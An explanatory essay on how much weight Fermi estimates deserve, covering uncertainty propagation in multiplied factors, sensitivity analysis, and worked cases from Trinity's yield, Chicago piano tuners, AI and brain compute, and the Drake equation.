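# When rough estimates built on unmeasured factors should count as evidence

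## Rough estimates made by multiplying factors

A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation of a quantity that the estimator cannot look up or measure. The estimator splits the quantity into factors that are easier to judge, puts a number on each, and multiplies them. The EA Forum's *Fermi estimate*, a glossary entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, sets the target at an answer within about a factor of ten. Physics teachers use such problems as exercises, and AAPT's *Fermi Questions*, a column in the journal *The Physics Teacher*, ran new ones in 2024. Researchers also use the method for quantities that nobody can check, such as the number of civilizations in the galaxy, the chance of a reactor accident, or the computing power that human-level artificial intelligence would need.

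Fermi estimates are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who watched the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, from about ten miles away on July 16, 1945. As the blast wave passed, he dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet and saw them shift by about 2½ metres. From that he estimated the explosion at 10 kilotons of TNT, according to his account in Atomic Archive's *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*. The best modern figure is 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2, from *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), which analysed thirteen samples of the glass that the explosion left on the ground. The earlier official value was 21 kilotons. Fermi's estimate was low by a factor of about 2.5, though part of the bomb's energy left as radiation and did not push the air.

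### Piano tuners in Chicago

Fermi gave his students at the University of Chicago problems of this kind, the best known of which asks how many piano tuners work in the city. NASA's teaching page *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem* starts with a population of about 3 million. At four people to a family, that makes 750,000 families, and if one family in five owns a piano, the city has 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year services 1,000 a year. Dividing 150,000 by 1,000 gives 150 tuners. This is still a product of factors, because dividing by 1,000 is the same as multiplying by 1/1,000. The page doesn't state one factor, the number of tunings each piano gets per year, which the calculation takes to be one.

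Outlook Business' book excerpt *Upgrading Your Vision* uses the same method with different guesses, and its author admits that several of them came out of a "black box".

| Factor | NASA | Outlook Business |
|---|---|---|
| People in Chicago | 3 million | 2.5 million |
| Pianos per person | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Tunings per piano per year | 1 (unstated) | 1 |
| Tunings per tuner per year | 1,000 | 800 |
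| Piano tuners | 150 | 63 |

The two answers differ by a factor of 2.4, and nearly all of the gap comes from the number of pianos per person. The guesses about population and workload differ too, but those differences almost cancel.

Either answer is hard to check. The excerpt reports 83 listings for piano tuners in the Chicago yellow pages, many of them duplicates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* puts 350 people in the trade in the Chicago metropolitan area; the bureau's figure a year earlier was 290. That count is inflated because it includes repairers of every kind of instrument and suburbs that reach into Indiana and Wisconsin, but it also misses the self-employed. Both estimates are probably within an order of magnitude of the truth, but these checks can't show which is closer.

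### Orders of magnitude, medians and spread

Errors in a product are easiest to follow on a logarithmic scale, where each step of 1 multiplies the quantity by ten. A number's position on that scale is its base-10 logarithm. 100 is at 2 and 1,000 is at 3, while the two answers above are at 1.8 and 2.2, so the gap between them is about 0.4 orders of magnitude. The scale suits this kind of estimate because multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. An answer three times too high is also as far from the true value on this scale as an answer three times too low.

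The middle of a range depends on the scale used. In *Fermi Estimates*, Muehlhauser (2013) estimates how long the average 15-year-old watches television each day, and is confident only that the answer is between 2 and 400 minutes. The ordinary average of those bounds is 201 minutes, which is about half the upper bound but a hundred times the lower one. He recommends the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two bounds, which is about 28 minutes and lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

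If uncertainty about a quantity forms a bell curve on that scale, the quantity has a log-normal distribution. The midpoint of the curve is the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below. The spread is the curve's standard deviation, measured in orders of magnitude. About two-thirds of the probability lies within one spread of the median on either side. Suppose Muehlhauser is 90 percent sure of his television range. A 90 percent range covers about 3.3 standard deviations, and the distance from 2 to 400 is 2.3 orders of magnitude, so the spread is 0.7, or a factor of five. He should then assign a probability of about two-thirds to a figure between roughly 6 and 140 minutes. The distribution's long tail of high values pulls its mean above the median, to about 100 minutes, so anyone who reports a single estimate from such a range needs to say whether it is the median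 or the mean.

A reader's prior is their belief before taking the estimate into account, and their posterior is their belief afterwards. Both are distributions, each with its own median and spread.

### Three kinds of unmeasured factor

A factor is unmeasured when its value comes from judgment, a stand-in quantity or a plausible range. This definition covers three rather different situations.

Some factors have a definite value that could be measured, but the estimator lacks the measurement and has to guess. The two piano estimates, for example, differ fivefold on how many pianos Chicagoans keep at home, and a survey of a few hundred households would largely settle the question.

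Other factors are given a value that was measured for something else. Muehlhauser estimated that passenger-jet crashes had killed 6,000 people in twenty years, then tried to check the estimate. He found records of 28,021 deaths from 1993 to 2012, including deaths on cargo flights. The records broke down accidents by type of flight, but not deaths, and 52.28 percent of the accidents involved the types he had in mind. He applied that percentage to the deaths and got 14,649, which was supposed to be the true answer. This calculation uses the share of accidents as the share of deaths, and the two could easily differ, since a full airliner carries far more people than a cargo plane.

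Fermi's estimate of the yield at Trinity also depended on an unmeasured factor. He left no record of how he got from a 2½-metre shift in scraps of paper to ten thousand tons, and Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, tried to reconstruct the steps. The shift of the paper, together with a theoretical value for the thickness of the pressure wave, gives the peak speed of the air, about 3.4 metres per second. That speed gives the energy in the blast wave at that distance, about 1.5 kilotons. To get the bomb's yield, Fermi then had to divide by the fraction of its energy that was still in the blast wave ten miles out. Nobody had measured that fraction for a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos had blast data from small conventional charges, mostly of 67 pounds, but the data did not extend to pressures as low as the one that reached Fermi. Katz thinks Fermi used a formula from wartime blast theory, which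 gives a fraction of 0.15 and hence a yield of 10 kilotons. With the same paper measurement, an early computer calculation, which may not have existed yet, would have given a fraction of about 0.016 and a yield near 90 kilotons.

Later work on the same explosion shows that a stable estimate can be weak evidence about the factors behind it. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026) describes an analysis of radioactive caesium in glass from the site. The analysis assumed that 1 percent of all the fission products had settled evenly over 3.8 square kilometres, and it gave a yield of 13 kilotons. A second group applied the method and got results that varied by a factor of four and averaged 40 kilotons. The 2026 paper replaced two of the inputs, the area of the glass and the amount of caesium that fission produces directly, but the corrections nearly cancelled and the old results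 barely changed.

The last kind of factor is too poorly defined to measure. Suppose the question had been how many *serious* pianists Chicago has. A survey could correctly count people who own a piano, people who practise daily, or people who have performed in public. But "the fraction who are serious" would have no right value until somebody chose a definition, no matter how much data they collected or how long they waited.

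### Two estimates about computing

Two products from the study of artificial intelligence show the contrast. Both count FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer uses to train an AI model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × running time

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves in practice. In an invented example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent utilization for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider may have to guess some of these factors, because developers do not always publish them, but each has a true value. The developer knows how many chips it ran and for how long, and can work out the utilization from its logs, so its records would settle a disagreement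 between outsiders about the total.

The second product is the computing that a human brain performs:

brain compute per second = number of synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Synapses are the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to one another. Researchers can count them in tissue samples and scale up, and can record firing rates from some cells in some animals, so the first two factors rest on measurement, partly of stand-ins. The number of operations per signal depends on a judgment about how much of the cell's chemistry and timing a computer would need to reproduce, and for what purpose, because a synapse does not literally perform arithmetic. Measurement could not settle this choice, since two neuroscientists could agree about every physical event at a synapse and still choose 1 and 1,000, making their totals differ by a factor of 1,000.

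The two formulas look alike because each multiplies a few factors to get a large number. A reader who sees only the results, both written in powers of ten, cannot tell that one of them depends on a definition.

### Evidential weight

The evidential weight of an estimate is how much it should change someone's prior belief, whether in its median or its spread. If the posterior should be the same as the prior, the estimate has no evidential weight for that person, however much work went into it.

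An estimate can be useful without having much of this. The funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) makes back-of-the-envelope calculations of the social return on its grants. Its *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) presents them as a tool that helps clarify a grant's expected impact. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, adds that staff do not decide on the calculations alone and also consider things that are hard to model, such as the quality of a grantee's leadership. That seems the right way to treat them. Writing out the factors shows colleagues where they disagree and which number would be worth some research, even when the total is too uncertain to change anyone's mind.

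Evidential weight also differs from what John Maynard Keynes meant by "weight" in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which is the amount of relevant evidence behind a judgment, whichever way that evidence points. When a belief has more weight in Keynes's sense, a new estimate can have less evidential weight. Someone who has gone through a complete register of Chicago's piano tuners already has so much evidence about their number that the calculation ending in 150 has almost no evidential weight for them. A visitor who has never thought about the matter might reasonably change their belief a lot in response to the same calculation.

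Even the visitor starts with some knowledge, though. *Fermi Calculation Examples*, a page on the website Gwern.net, points out that Chicago must have fewer piano tuners than people, and many fewer because tuners are rare. Multiplying their own guesses can teach estimators something, even though the product only restates what they already believed, because people do not work out everything that their beliefs imply. Someone who would have said 2,000 tuners, but who accepts each step of the calculation that ends in 150, holds conflicting views and must give up either the 2,000 or one of the steps.

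When a calculation conflicts with something else we believe, it is not obvious which to reject, and sometimes it should be the calculation. Muehlhauser estimated the number of new cars sold in the United States each year by multiplying sales per dealership, dealerships per town, towns per county and the number of counties. He got about a billion and immediately rejected the figure as too high for a country of 300 million people. (His guess of 300 towns of at least 10,000 people in each of 2,500 counties implies a population of at least 7.5 billion.) He then started again from the population, guessed that a third of Americans own a car and that one owner in twenty buys a new one in a given year, and got 5 million. He looked up the figure afterwards and found 5.5 million.

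When we don't already have a firm belief about the answer, it is hard to tell whether multiplying guesses has produced a good estimate. Muehlhauser could discard a result nearly two hundred times too high because he had a firm prior about how many cars people buy. Hardly anyone has a comparable prior about how many operations a brain performs, so an error of that size could go unnoticed there.

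## How uncertainty grows as factors are multiplied

On the logarithmic scale, the gap between the two estimates of how many piano tuners Chicago has is the sum of the gaps between their factors. The errors in a product's factors add in the same way, and the rule for combining uncertainties follows from that.

### The square-root rule

Write the estimate as a product of n factors and take logarithms:

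log Y = log X₁ + log X₂ + … + log Xₙ

If the guess for the first factor is off by e₁ orders of magnitude, the guess for the second by e₂, and so on, then the answer is off by the sum e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. The estimator doesn't know these errors but may know roughly how large they tend to be. The spread describes their typical size, and its square, the variance, is the average of the squared error. With two factors, the squared error of the answer is

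(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

The first two terms average out to the two variances. The term 2e₁e₂ is positive when both guesses err in the same direction and negative when they err in opposite directions. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the positive and negative cases balance and this term averages zero. The variances therefore add, and the same argument extends to any number of factors:

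total spread = √(spread₁² + spread₂² + … + spreadₙ²)

If five factors are each uncertain by a factor of 2 (0.30 orders of magnitude) and their errors are independent, their product is uncertain by √5 × 0.30 = 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4.7. If all five were off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose each of the five guesses is equally likely to be double the true value or half of it. There are 32 equally likely combinations. In 20 of them, the guesses split three to two and the answer is off by a factor of 2. In 10, they split four to one and it is off by a factor of 8. In the other 2, all five err in the same direction and it is off by a factor of 32. The typical size of these errors on the logarithmic scale is a factor of 4.7, although no combination produces exactly that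 error.

The rule holds whatever the shape of each factor's distribution, but shape affects whether about two-thirds of the probability lies within one spread of the median. That fraction is safest to assume when many factors contribute, because the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a bell curve. *Charged-Particle Thermonuclear Reaction Rates* (2010) uses this argument to justify log-normal distributions for products. White, Rimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Errors in Chemical Kinetics*, apply it to the speeds of chemical reactions, but call it a well-motivated assumption that nobody has proved for their measurements. If one factor is far more uncertain than the rest, the product's distribution mostly takes the shape of that factor's, which may not be a bell curve.

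"Off by a factor of 2" also needs a stated probability. If it means a 68 percent range, the five factors give the 4.7 above. If it means a 90 percent range, each factor's spread is only 0.18 and the typical error of the product is 2.6. Two expert panels that evaluate atmospheric reaction rates both publish multiply-or-divide factors, but White and colleagues note that the panels attach different probabilities to them. Published values often have no stated range. Among 330 published measurements of one well-studied type of reaction, 35.8 percent had no stated uncertainty, and none had a full accounting of every source of error.

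### Do the errors cancel?

Independent errors in a Fermi estimate partly cancel, so the likely error is smaller than the worst case. People usually defend Fermi estimates on this basis, but each additional uncertain factor still increases the likely error, so a long calculation tends to be less accurate than a short one.

| Factors, each off by about 2 | Typical error of the product | Worst case |
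|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 32 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 22 | about a million |

The typical error grows in every row. An independent factor can only add to the variance, since a square is never negative. For factors of similar uncertainty, the logarithm of the error grows with the square root of the number of factors (Johnston, Rickett and Jones, 2014, *Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning*). In the worst case it grows faster, with the number of factors itself.

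In most real estimates, some factors are more uncertain than others. For example, a product might have four independent factors. A and B each have a spread of 0.5, so they are typically off by a factor of about 3. C has a spread of 1, or a factor of 10, and D has a spread of 2, or a factor of 100. The variances are 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 4, which add up to 5.5, so the total spread is √5.5 ≈ 2.35. The product is therefore typically off by a factor of about 220.

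D accounts for 73 percent of the variance (4 of 5.5 units), C for 18 percent, and A and B for less than 5 percent each. Research on D would therefore reduce the total spread most. Measuring A and B exactly, which might take two separate studies, would lower it only from 2.35 to 2.24. Halving the spread of D instead would lower it to 1.58, although D would still be uncertain by a factor of ten. C and D would then each account for 40 percent of the remaining variance, so it would make sense to work on either.

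In practice, estimators are tempted to refine A and B because data on them is easier to find. The resulting estimate can have three well-researched factors and still be about as uncertain as its one guessed factor.

### Correlated errors

The square-root rule depends on independence, and guessed factors often fail that condition. One person may supply all of them and be optimistic throughout, or several may come from the same unrepresentative data. Then the guesses tend to err in the same direction, and the term 2e₁e₂ no longer averages zero. For two factors the variance becomes

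total variance = spread₁² + spread₂² + 2 × correlation × spread₁ × spread₂

and a product of more factors has one such extra term for every pair. The correlation runs from −1 to 1. When it is 1 for every pair, the expression is a perfect square and the spreads simply add.

| The four factors A, B, C and D | Total spread | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.35 | 220 |
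| A and B measured exactly | 2.24 | 170 |
| Spread of D halved | 1.58 | 38 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 3.28 | 1,900 |
| Fully correlated errors | 4 | 10,000 |

Correlation between errors increases the total error most when many factors are multiplied. If five estimates are each off by a factor of about 2, the typical error in their product is a factor of 4.7 when the errors are independent, but about 15 when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Five estimates form 10 pairs and ten form 45, so as more are added, the shared part of the error soon outweighs the part that cancels out.

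Errors in the factors can also be negatively correlated, which reduces the error in their product. Someone who knows Chicago's population but not its number of families may guess too many families and, to match the known total, too few people in each. The product of those two guesses is then more accurate than either one. The errors offset each other only because the estimator already had information about the product.

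### Mean and median

A wide spread also opens a gap between the two numbers that an estimator might report. For a log-normal distribution, the relation that Johnston and colleagues use is

mean = median × exp(s²/2)

where s is the spread in natural logarithms, equal to 2.303 times the spread in orders of magnitude. At a spread of 0.5 the mean is about twice the median, which rarely matters in a rough estimate. At a spread of 1 it is about 14 times the median, and at a spread of 2 about 40,000 times.

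The median and the mean are both correct, but they have different uses. A reader who wants to know how large the quantity is should get the median, along with a range. The mean would badly mislead this reader, because at a spread of 2 the true value has only about a 1 percent chance of being that high.

The mean is the right summary for decisions in which costs or benefits are proportional to the quantity. Suppose the damage from industrial accidents has a median of $1 million and a spread of 1. An insurer that sets aside $1 million per accident will cover half of the accidents but still go bankrupt, because the mean damage is $14 million.

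That example assumes that the spread describes real differences between accidents, which average out over many claims. Johnston and colleagues distinguish this variability from imprecision, which is ignorance about a single fixed value. If the insurer is instead unsure about one number that affects every claim, a larger portfolio offers no protection, because all the bills will be high or low together. The mean is still the expected cost per claim, but the insurer also needs to know how high that cost could be.

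When the spread is very wide, even a reader who needs the mean should be wary of it. With a spread of 2, half of the mean comes from values more than nine orders of magnitude above the median. The distribution gives those values a total probability of about two in a million, and no estimator has grounds for such a precise judgment. If a physical limit rules out anything more than 10,000 times the median, only the top 2 percent of the distribution is lost, yet the mean falls from 40,000 times the original median to about 190 times. An estimator who reports such a mean should also report the highest value that the calculation allowed.

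The means of independent factors multiply to give the mean of the product, but this doesn't work for ratios. Johnston and colleagues take two log-normal quantities with means of 0.1 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation as large as its mean, and ask what proportion of the total the smaller one makes up. Using the means alone gives 0.1, but the true average proportion is about 0.144. Dividing by the mean of an uncertain factor also gives the wrong average. If the number of pianos a tuner services each year had a spread of 0.5, dividing by its mean would put the average number of tuners too low by a factor of nearly four. Medians of log-normal factors can be both multiplied and divided, so it is easier to work in medians and convert to a mean at the end. An estimator shouldn't multiply "best guesses" that are partly medians and partly means, since the result is neither.

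### Uncertainty in an exponent

So far every factor has entered the product once. Some calculations instead raise an uncertain number to a power, most often when they project growth:

final value = starting value × (yearly growth factor)^years

On the logarithmic scale, this becomes

log(final value) = log(starting value) + years × log(yearly growth factor)

When a projection applies the same growth factor every year, any error in that factor is raised to the power of the number of years. Suppose the starting value and the yearly growth factor are each uncertain by a factor of 1.25, and the projection runs for twenty years. The uncertainty in the starting value makes the result uncertain by a factor of 1.25, however long the projection runs, while the uncertainty in the growth factor makes it uncertain by a factor of 1.25²⁰, or about 87.

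The errors here are fully correlated, because a wrong growth rate repeats the same error in each of the twenty years. If the average rate were known and growth merely fluctuated from year to year, by an independent factor of 1.25 each time, the square-root rule would apply and the result would typically be off by a factor of only 2.7. Forecasts of AI that extrapolate growth in computing power for decades therefore depend heavily on whether the uncertainty is about the average rate or about yearly fluctuations around it.

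Chemistry has a version without time in it. The Arrhenius equation, which White and colleagues use for the effect of temperature on a reaction, makes the reaction's rate constant proportional to

A × exp(−E/RT)

where A is a multiplier, E is the activation energy, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. An error of 10 percent in A changes the rate by 10 percent. For a reaction at 25 °C with an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole, an error of 10 percent in E changes the rate by a factor of about 7.5.

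The factor with the largest percentage uncertainty doesn't always add the most uncertainty to the final estimate. Over twenty years, a growth rate known to within 25 percent may add far more than a starting value known to within a factor of 3, because the error in the growth rate compounds each year.

### Finding the factor that matters

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible. Researchers often confuse the two. Variance-based sensitivity analysis gives each input the fraction of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if that input were fixed at its true value. The 73 percent for factor D is this fraction, calculated on the logarithmic scale.

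More complicated formulas need a simulation. The analyst draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Johnston and colleagues built an online calculator, Caladis, that does this. They used it to estimate the number of free hydrogen ions in an *E. coli* bacterium from a cell volume between 0.1 and 3.5 cubic micrometres and a pH between 7.2 and 7.8. The average was about 37 ions, with a 14 percent chance of fewer than 10 and a 3 percent chance of more than 100. The program then narrowed each input's distribution by a tenth to see how much the result narrowed. Narrowing the volume had more effect than narrowing the pH, so a biologist who wanted a better estimate should measure volume first.

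Many analysts use a simpler method. They move one input up and down while holding the others at their central values, record how the result changes, and repeat this for each input. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers on valuing the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment, and found that this one-at-a-time approach still dominated. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from many fields and found that about a third used it.

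Varying one factor at a time can work for a pure product with independent errors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, so changing one factor has the same proportional effect whatever the values of the others. An analyst can still misuse the approach in two ways.

Changing every factor by the same percentage doesn't show which one contributes most to the uncertainty. Doubling any factor of a product doubles the answer, so A, B, C and D would all look equally important, although D contributes sixteen times as much variance as A. Kozlova and Yeomans criticize spider diagrams for this reason, since these popular charts require equal percentage changes for every input. Each factor should instead move in proportion to its own spread.

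The other mistake is to treat the largest single change as the uncertainty of the whole product. Moving D by one spread changes the answer by a factor of 100, but the product's typical error is a factor of 220, or 1,900 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Testing one factor at a time cannot reveal correlations.

When a formula contains sums as well as products, varying one input at a time can miss the main source of uncertainty. Consider the formula X × Y + Z, with central values of 1 for X, 1 for Y and 100 for Z, which gives 101. Suppose that X and Y could each be a hundred times higher. Raising either one alone gives 200, about double the original result, but raising both gives 10,100. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing two inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to illustrate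 how much such tests can overlook. If ten inputs each have a range, their possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube, and the points reached by moving one input at a time all lie within a sphere that takes up a quarter of one percent of the cube.

Variance-based analysis detects interactions by calculating a second number for each input, the total index, which is the input's own share plus the shares of every interaction it takes part in. A total index larger than the input's own share is a sign of interactions, according to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, a 2025 survey of these methods.

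When the four-factor product is measured in ordinary units rather than on the log scale, almost all of its variance comes from interactions between factors. If all four factors are log-normal, D's own share of the variance falls from 73 percent to less than 0.04 percent, while its total index, which includes interactions, is close to 100 percent. Rare cases in which several factors are enormous at once account for nearly all of the variance. An analyst who ran standard software on the untransformed numbers and looked only at each factor's own share would conclude that D hardly mattered.

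Variance shares also assume independent inputs. The most widely used methods for calculating them can't handle dependent data, as Kozlova and Yeomans point out, although newer ones can. Dependence also makes the shares harder to interpret. If A, B, C and D were fully correlated, 66 percent of the variance would come from terms that belong to pairs of factors, and there is no obvious way to divide it among individual factors.

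### Does more detail make an estimate more uncertain?

*Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022) argues that adding detail to a model often makes its results vaguer, in large part because uncertain inputs can interact. A model with k uncertain inputs has 2ᵏ − k − 1 possible interactions, which is 4 for three inputs, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten. Each new input also adds its own error.

In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) tested whether uncertainty grows with the number of inputs and interactions in models whose predictions nobody can check against data. For each model, they counted the inputs that noticeably affected the result and found how many inputs had to interact to account for 99 percent of its variance. They also generated more than two million artificial models by combining 13 kinds of mathematical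 function at random. Uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, tended to rise as inputs and interactions increased together. With the number of inputs fixed at 15, adding interactions was enough to raise it. Extra inputs without higher-order interactions did not necessarily increase it, and some models of quite different complexity were equally uncertain.

Puy and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. One model traces radioactive material from a waste store through a surrounding buffer, into rock and groundwater, and then into people's drinking water. The number of influential inputs rose from 1 to 2, 5 and 6 along the way. Uncertainty grew at every stage, and it grew most where the material left the buffer. They conclude that regulators should set limits on the radioactivity that escapes from the buffer, which can be predicted fairly well, rather than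 on the eventual dose to humans. Among three epidemic models, the most detailed one gave the most uncertain results, but adding a simple vaccination component to the most basic model hardly changed its uncertainty.

Their third case, on irrigation, suggests a different reading of the whole result. To estimate how much water a crop needs, a modeller has to choose among some 50 equations for evaporation from soil and plants, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of 2 or more. When Puy and colleagues chose between those two at random in each run of the simulation, the result was much more uncertain than with either equation alone. But the two equations disagree whether or not a model includes both, so a modeller who uses only one gets a narrower range by ignoring the disagreement.

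Leaving a factor out of a product likewise amounts to setting it at 1 with a spread of zero. NASA's piano calculation leaves out the number of tunings per piano per year. Including that number with a realistic range would widen the estimate's stated uncertainty without making the estimate worse. So a simpler model with a narrower range is not necessarily more accurate. More detail can remove errors of omission while adding errors from uncertain inputs, and without data to check the result, a modeller can calculate only the second kind. The study does establish that detail alone gives no reason to expect a more precise answer.

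### When another factor helps

Splitting a quantity into factors reduces uncertainty when the estimator knows the parts sufficiently better than the whole. Using n independent factors with equal spreads improves on a direct guess only if each factor's spread is less than the direct guess's spread divided by the square root of n. With four factors, each must have less than half the spread of the direct guess. Braband and Schäbe (2015) calculate in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* that with ten factors, each must be about three times more certain than the result.

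Braband and Schäbe apply this to safety standards that sort hazards into classes one order of magnitude wide. Some methods in those standards sort the inputs into equally wide classes and then combine them, so the result is too uncertain to assign to a single class. Braband and Schäbe recommend input classes of half that width, a factor of √10, but even those allow only two or three multiplications or additions.

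Splitting factor D, which has a spread of 2, can lower or raise the uncertainty of the whole product. If an estimator replaces it with two independent factors that each have a spread of 1, their combined spread is 1.41, and the total for the product falls from 2.35 to 1.87. If each part instead has a spread of 1.5, their combined spread is 2.12 and the total rises to 2.45. If the parts have spreads of 1 but their errors are fully correlated, their combined spread is 2 and the total doesn't change. Experiments on decomposition can test whether people judge parts better than wholes.

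A factor that somebody can look up adds almost no uncertainty, but it may not remove any either. Chicago's population is on record, so anyone can write the number of piano tuners there as the population times the number of tuners per resident, but all of the uncertainty is then in the second factor. This helps only someone who already has some idea how common piano tuners are, perhaps from a town where they know the trade.

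## Single numbers against ranges: the Drake equation

In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote a formula for N, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Astronomers have measured the first two factors fairly well and the third in part. The other four are unmeasured, and Earth is the only example anyone has to go on. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, gave the seven factors these ranges:

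| Factor | Meaning | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | Measured |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | Measured, close to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star that has planets | 0.1 to 1 | Partly measured |
| f_l | Fraction of those where life starts | Near 0 to 1 | Unmeasured |
| f_i | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 | Unmeasured |
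| f_c | Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 | Unmeasured |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion | Unmeasured |

Even Earth's example is hard to use. About 5 billion species have lived here and one became technological, which suggests an f_i of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But Sandberg points out that we could just as well count groups of 10 million species, which gives 1 in 500, seven orders of magnitude higher.

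Multiplying one plausible value for each factor usually gives a large N, yet nobody has detected another civilization. This conflict is the Fermi paradox, named after Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes from entering each factor as a single number, as if its value were known.

### Nine factors between 0 and 0.2

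Their simplest illustration has nine invented factors, whose product is the chance that a given star has a civilization. All we know is that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. An estimator who enters the midpoint, 0.1, for each gets a chance of 10⁻⁹ per star. With 10¹¹ stars in the galaxy, that makes 100 expected civilizations, and the chance of there being none is

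(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

A simulation draws each of the nine factors at random from its range, multiplies them, and calculates the chance of an empty galaxy for that draw. Over many draws, the average chance is 21.45 percent.

The expected number of civilizations is still 100, because the means of independent factors multiply. But that mean depends heavily on a minority of draws in which most of the factors are high. If all nine factors were 0.2, the galaxy would have about 51,000 civilizations. The median draw gives about 9, and a quarter of the draws give an expected number below one.

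Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* illustrates the point with a coin toss. If God made 10 billion civilizations on heads and none on tails, the average would be 5 billion, but an empty sky should not surprise anyone.

As with the insurer's bills, it matters whether the ranges describe ignorance about one value or real differences that average out. In the nine-factor case, each factor has the same unknown value for every star. If the factors instead varied independently from star to star, the chance of an empty galaxy would go back to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. So ranges make an empty galaxy plausible only when they describe ignorance about a shared value, which is a fair description of our ignorance about how life begins.

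### Two calculations for the Milky Way

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected published estimates of each factor in the real Drake equation. They drew one estimate at random for each factor, multiplied the draws, and repeated the process. The median product was about 100 civilizations, but about 30 percent of the products were below one.

One objection is that resampling guesses only produces more guesses. Sandberg answers that the exercise describes the range of opinion among people who have studied the question. He adds that this range is probably biased towards a crowded galaxy, since sceptics write fewer papers about it. Apart from five much lower estimates, every published value of f_l lies between 0.001 and 1, which he considers far narrower than the science supports. If even this literature leaves a 30 percent chance of an empty galaxy, an honest account of the uncertainty should leave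 at least as much, but only if he is right about the direction of the bias.

Their main calculation uses the ranges in the table. For every factor except f_l, each order of magnitude within the range is equally likely. The mean of N is 27 million civilizations, the median is 0.32, and the chance that N is below one is 52 percent. N can be below one because it is an expected number. They put the chance that we are alone in the whole observable universe at 38 percent.

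Lumina, which makes modelling software, rebuilt the calculation and also ran it with the median of each factor in place of its range. The run with medians gave about 2,000 civilizations and a zero percent chance of an empty galaxy.

### The origin of life

Nearly all of the uncertainty in N comes from f_l, the fraction of habitable planets where life starts, which accounts for more than 99 percent of the variance on a logarithmic scale. If life started on every habitable planet, the chance of fewer than one civilization would fall from 52 percent to 10 percent. If we instead set the other six factors to the most optimistic values in their ranges, N becomes 10¹² × f_l, and the chance is still 41 percent.

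Sandberg, Drexler and Ord did not guess f_l directly. They treated the origin of life as a random event that happens at some rate λ per unit of volume and time. In a suitable volume V over a time t, life should start λVt times on average, and the chance that it starts at least once is

f_l = 1 − exp(−λVt)

When λVt is 1,000, life is practically certain. When λVt is 10⁻²⁰, f_l is about 10⁻²⁰ too.

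The time available is uncertain by at least 3 orders of magnitude. The volume is uncertain by 20 or more, because life might need an entire ocean or might start in pockets of brine on ice floes. Sandberg thinks the rate is uncertain by at least 100 orders of magnitude. The first molecule that could copy itself may have needed a long series of parts to fall into the right order by chance, and each additional part would multiply the odds against it. Or the chemistry may be easy enough for life to start in any warm puddle.

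The distribution they chose for λVt is log-normal, with a median of 1 and a spread of 50. Two-thirds of the probability therefore lies between 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁵⁰, a band 100 orders of magnitude wide. No experiment produced the 50. It is a judgment about how little anyone knows, and an obvious target for critics. Other spreads, with the same median, give roughly these results:

| Spread of λVt | Fewer than one civilization in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
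|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | under 1% |
| 22 | 48% | 25% |
| 50 | 52% | 38% |
| 100 | 54% | 44% |

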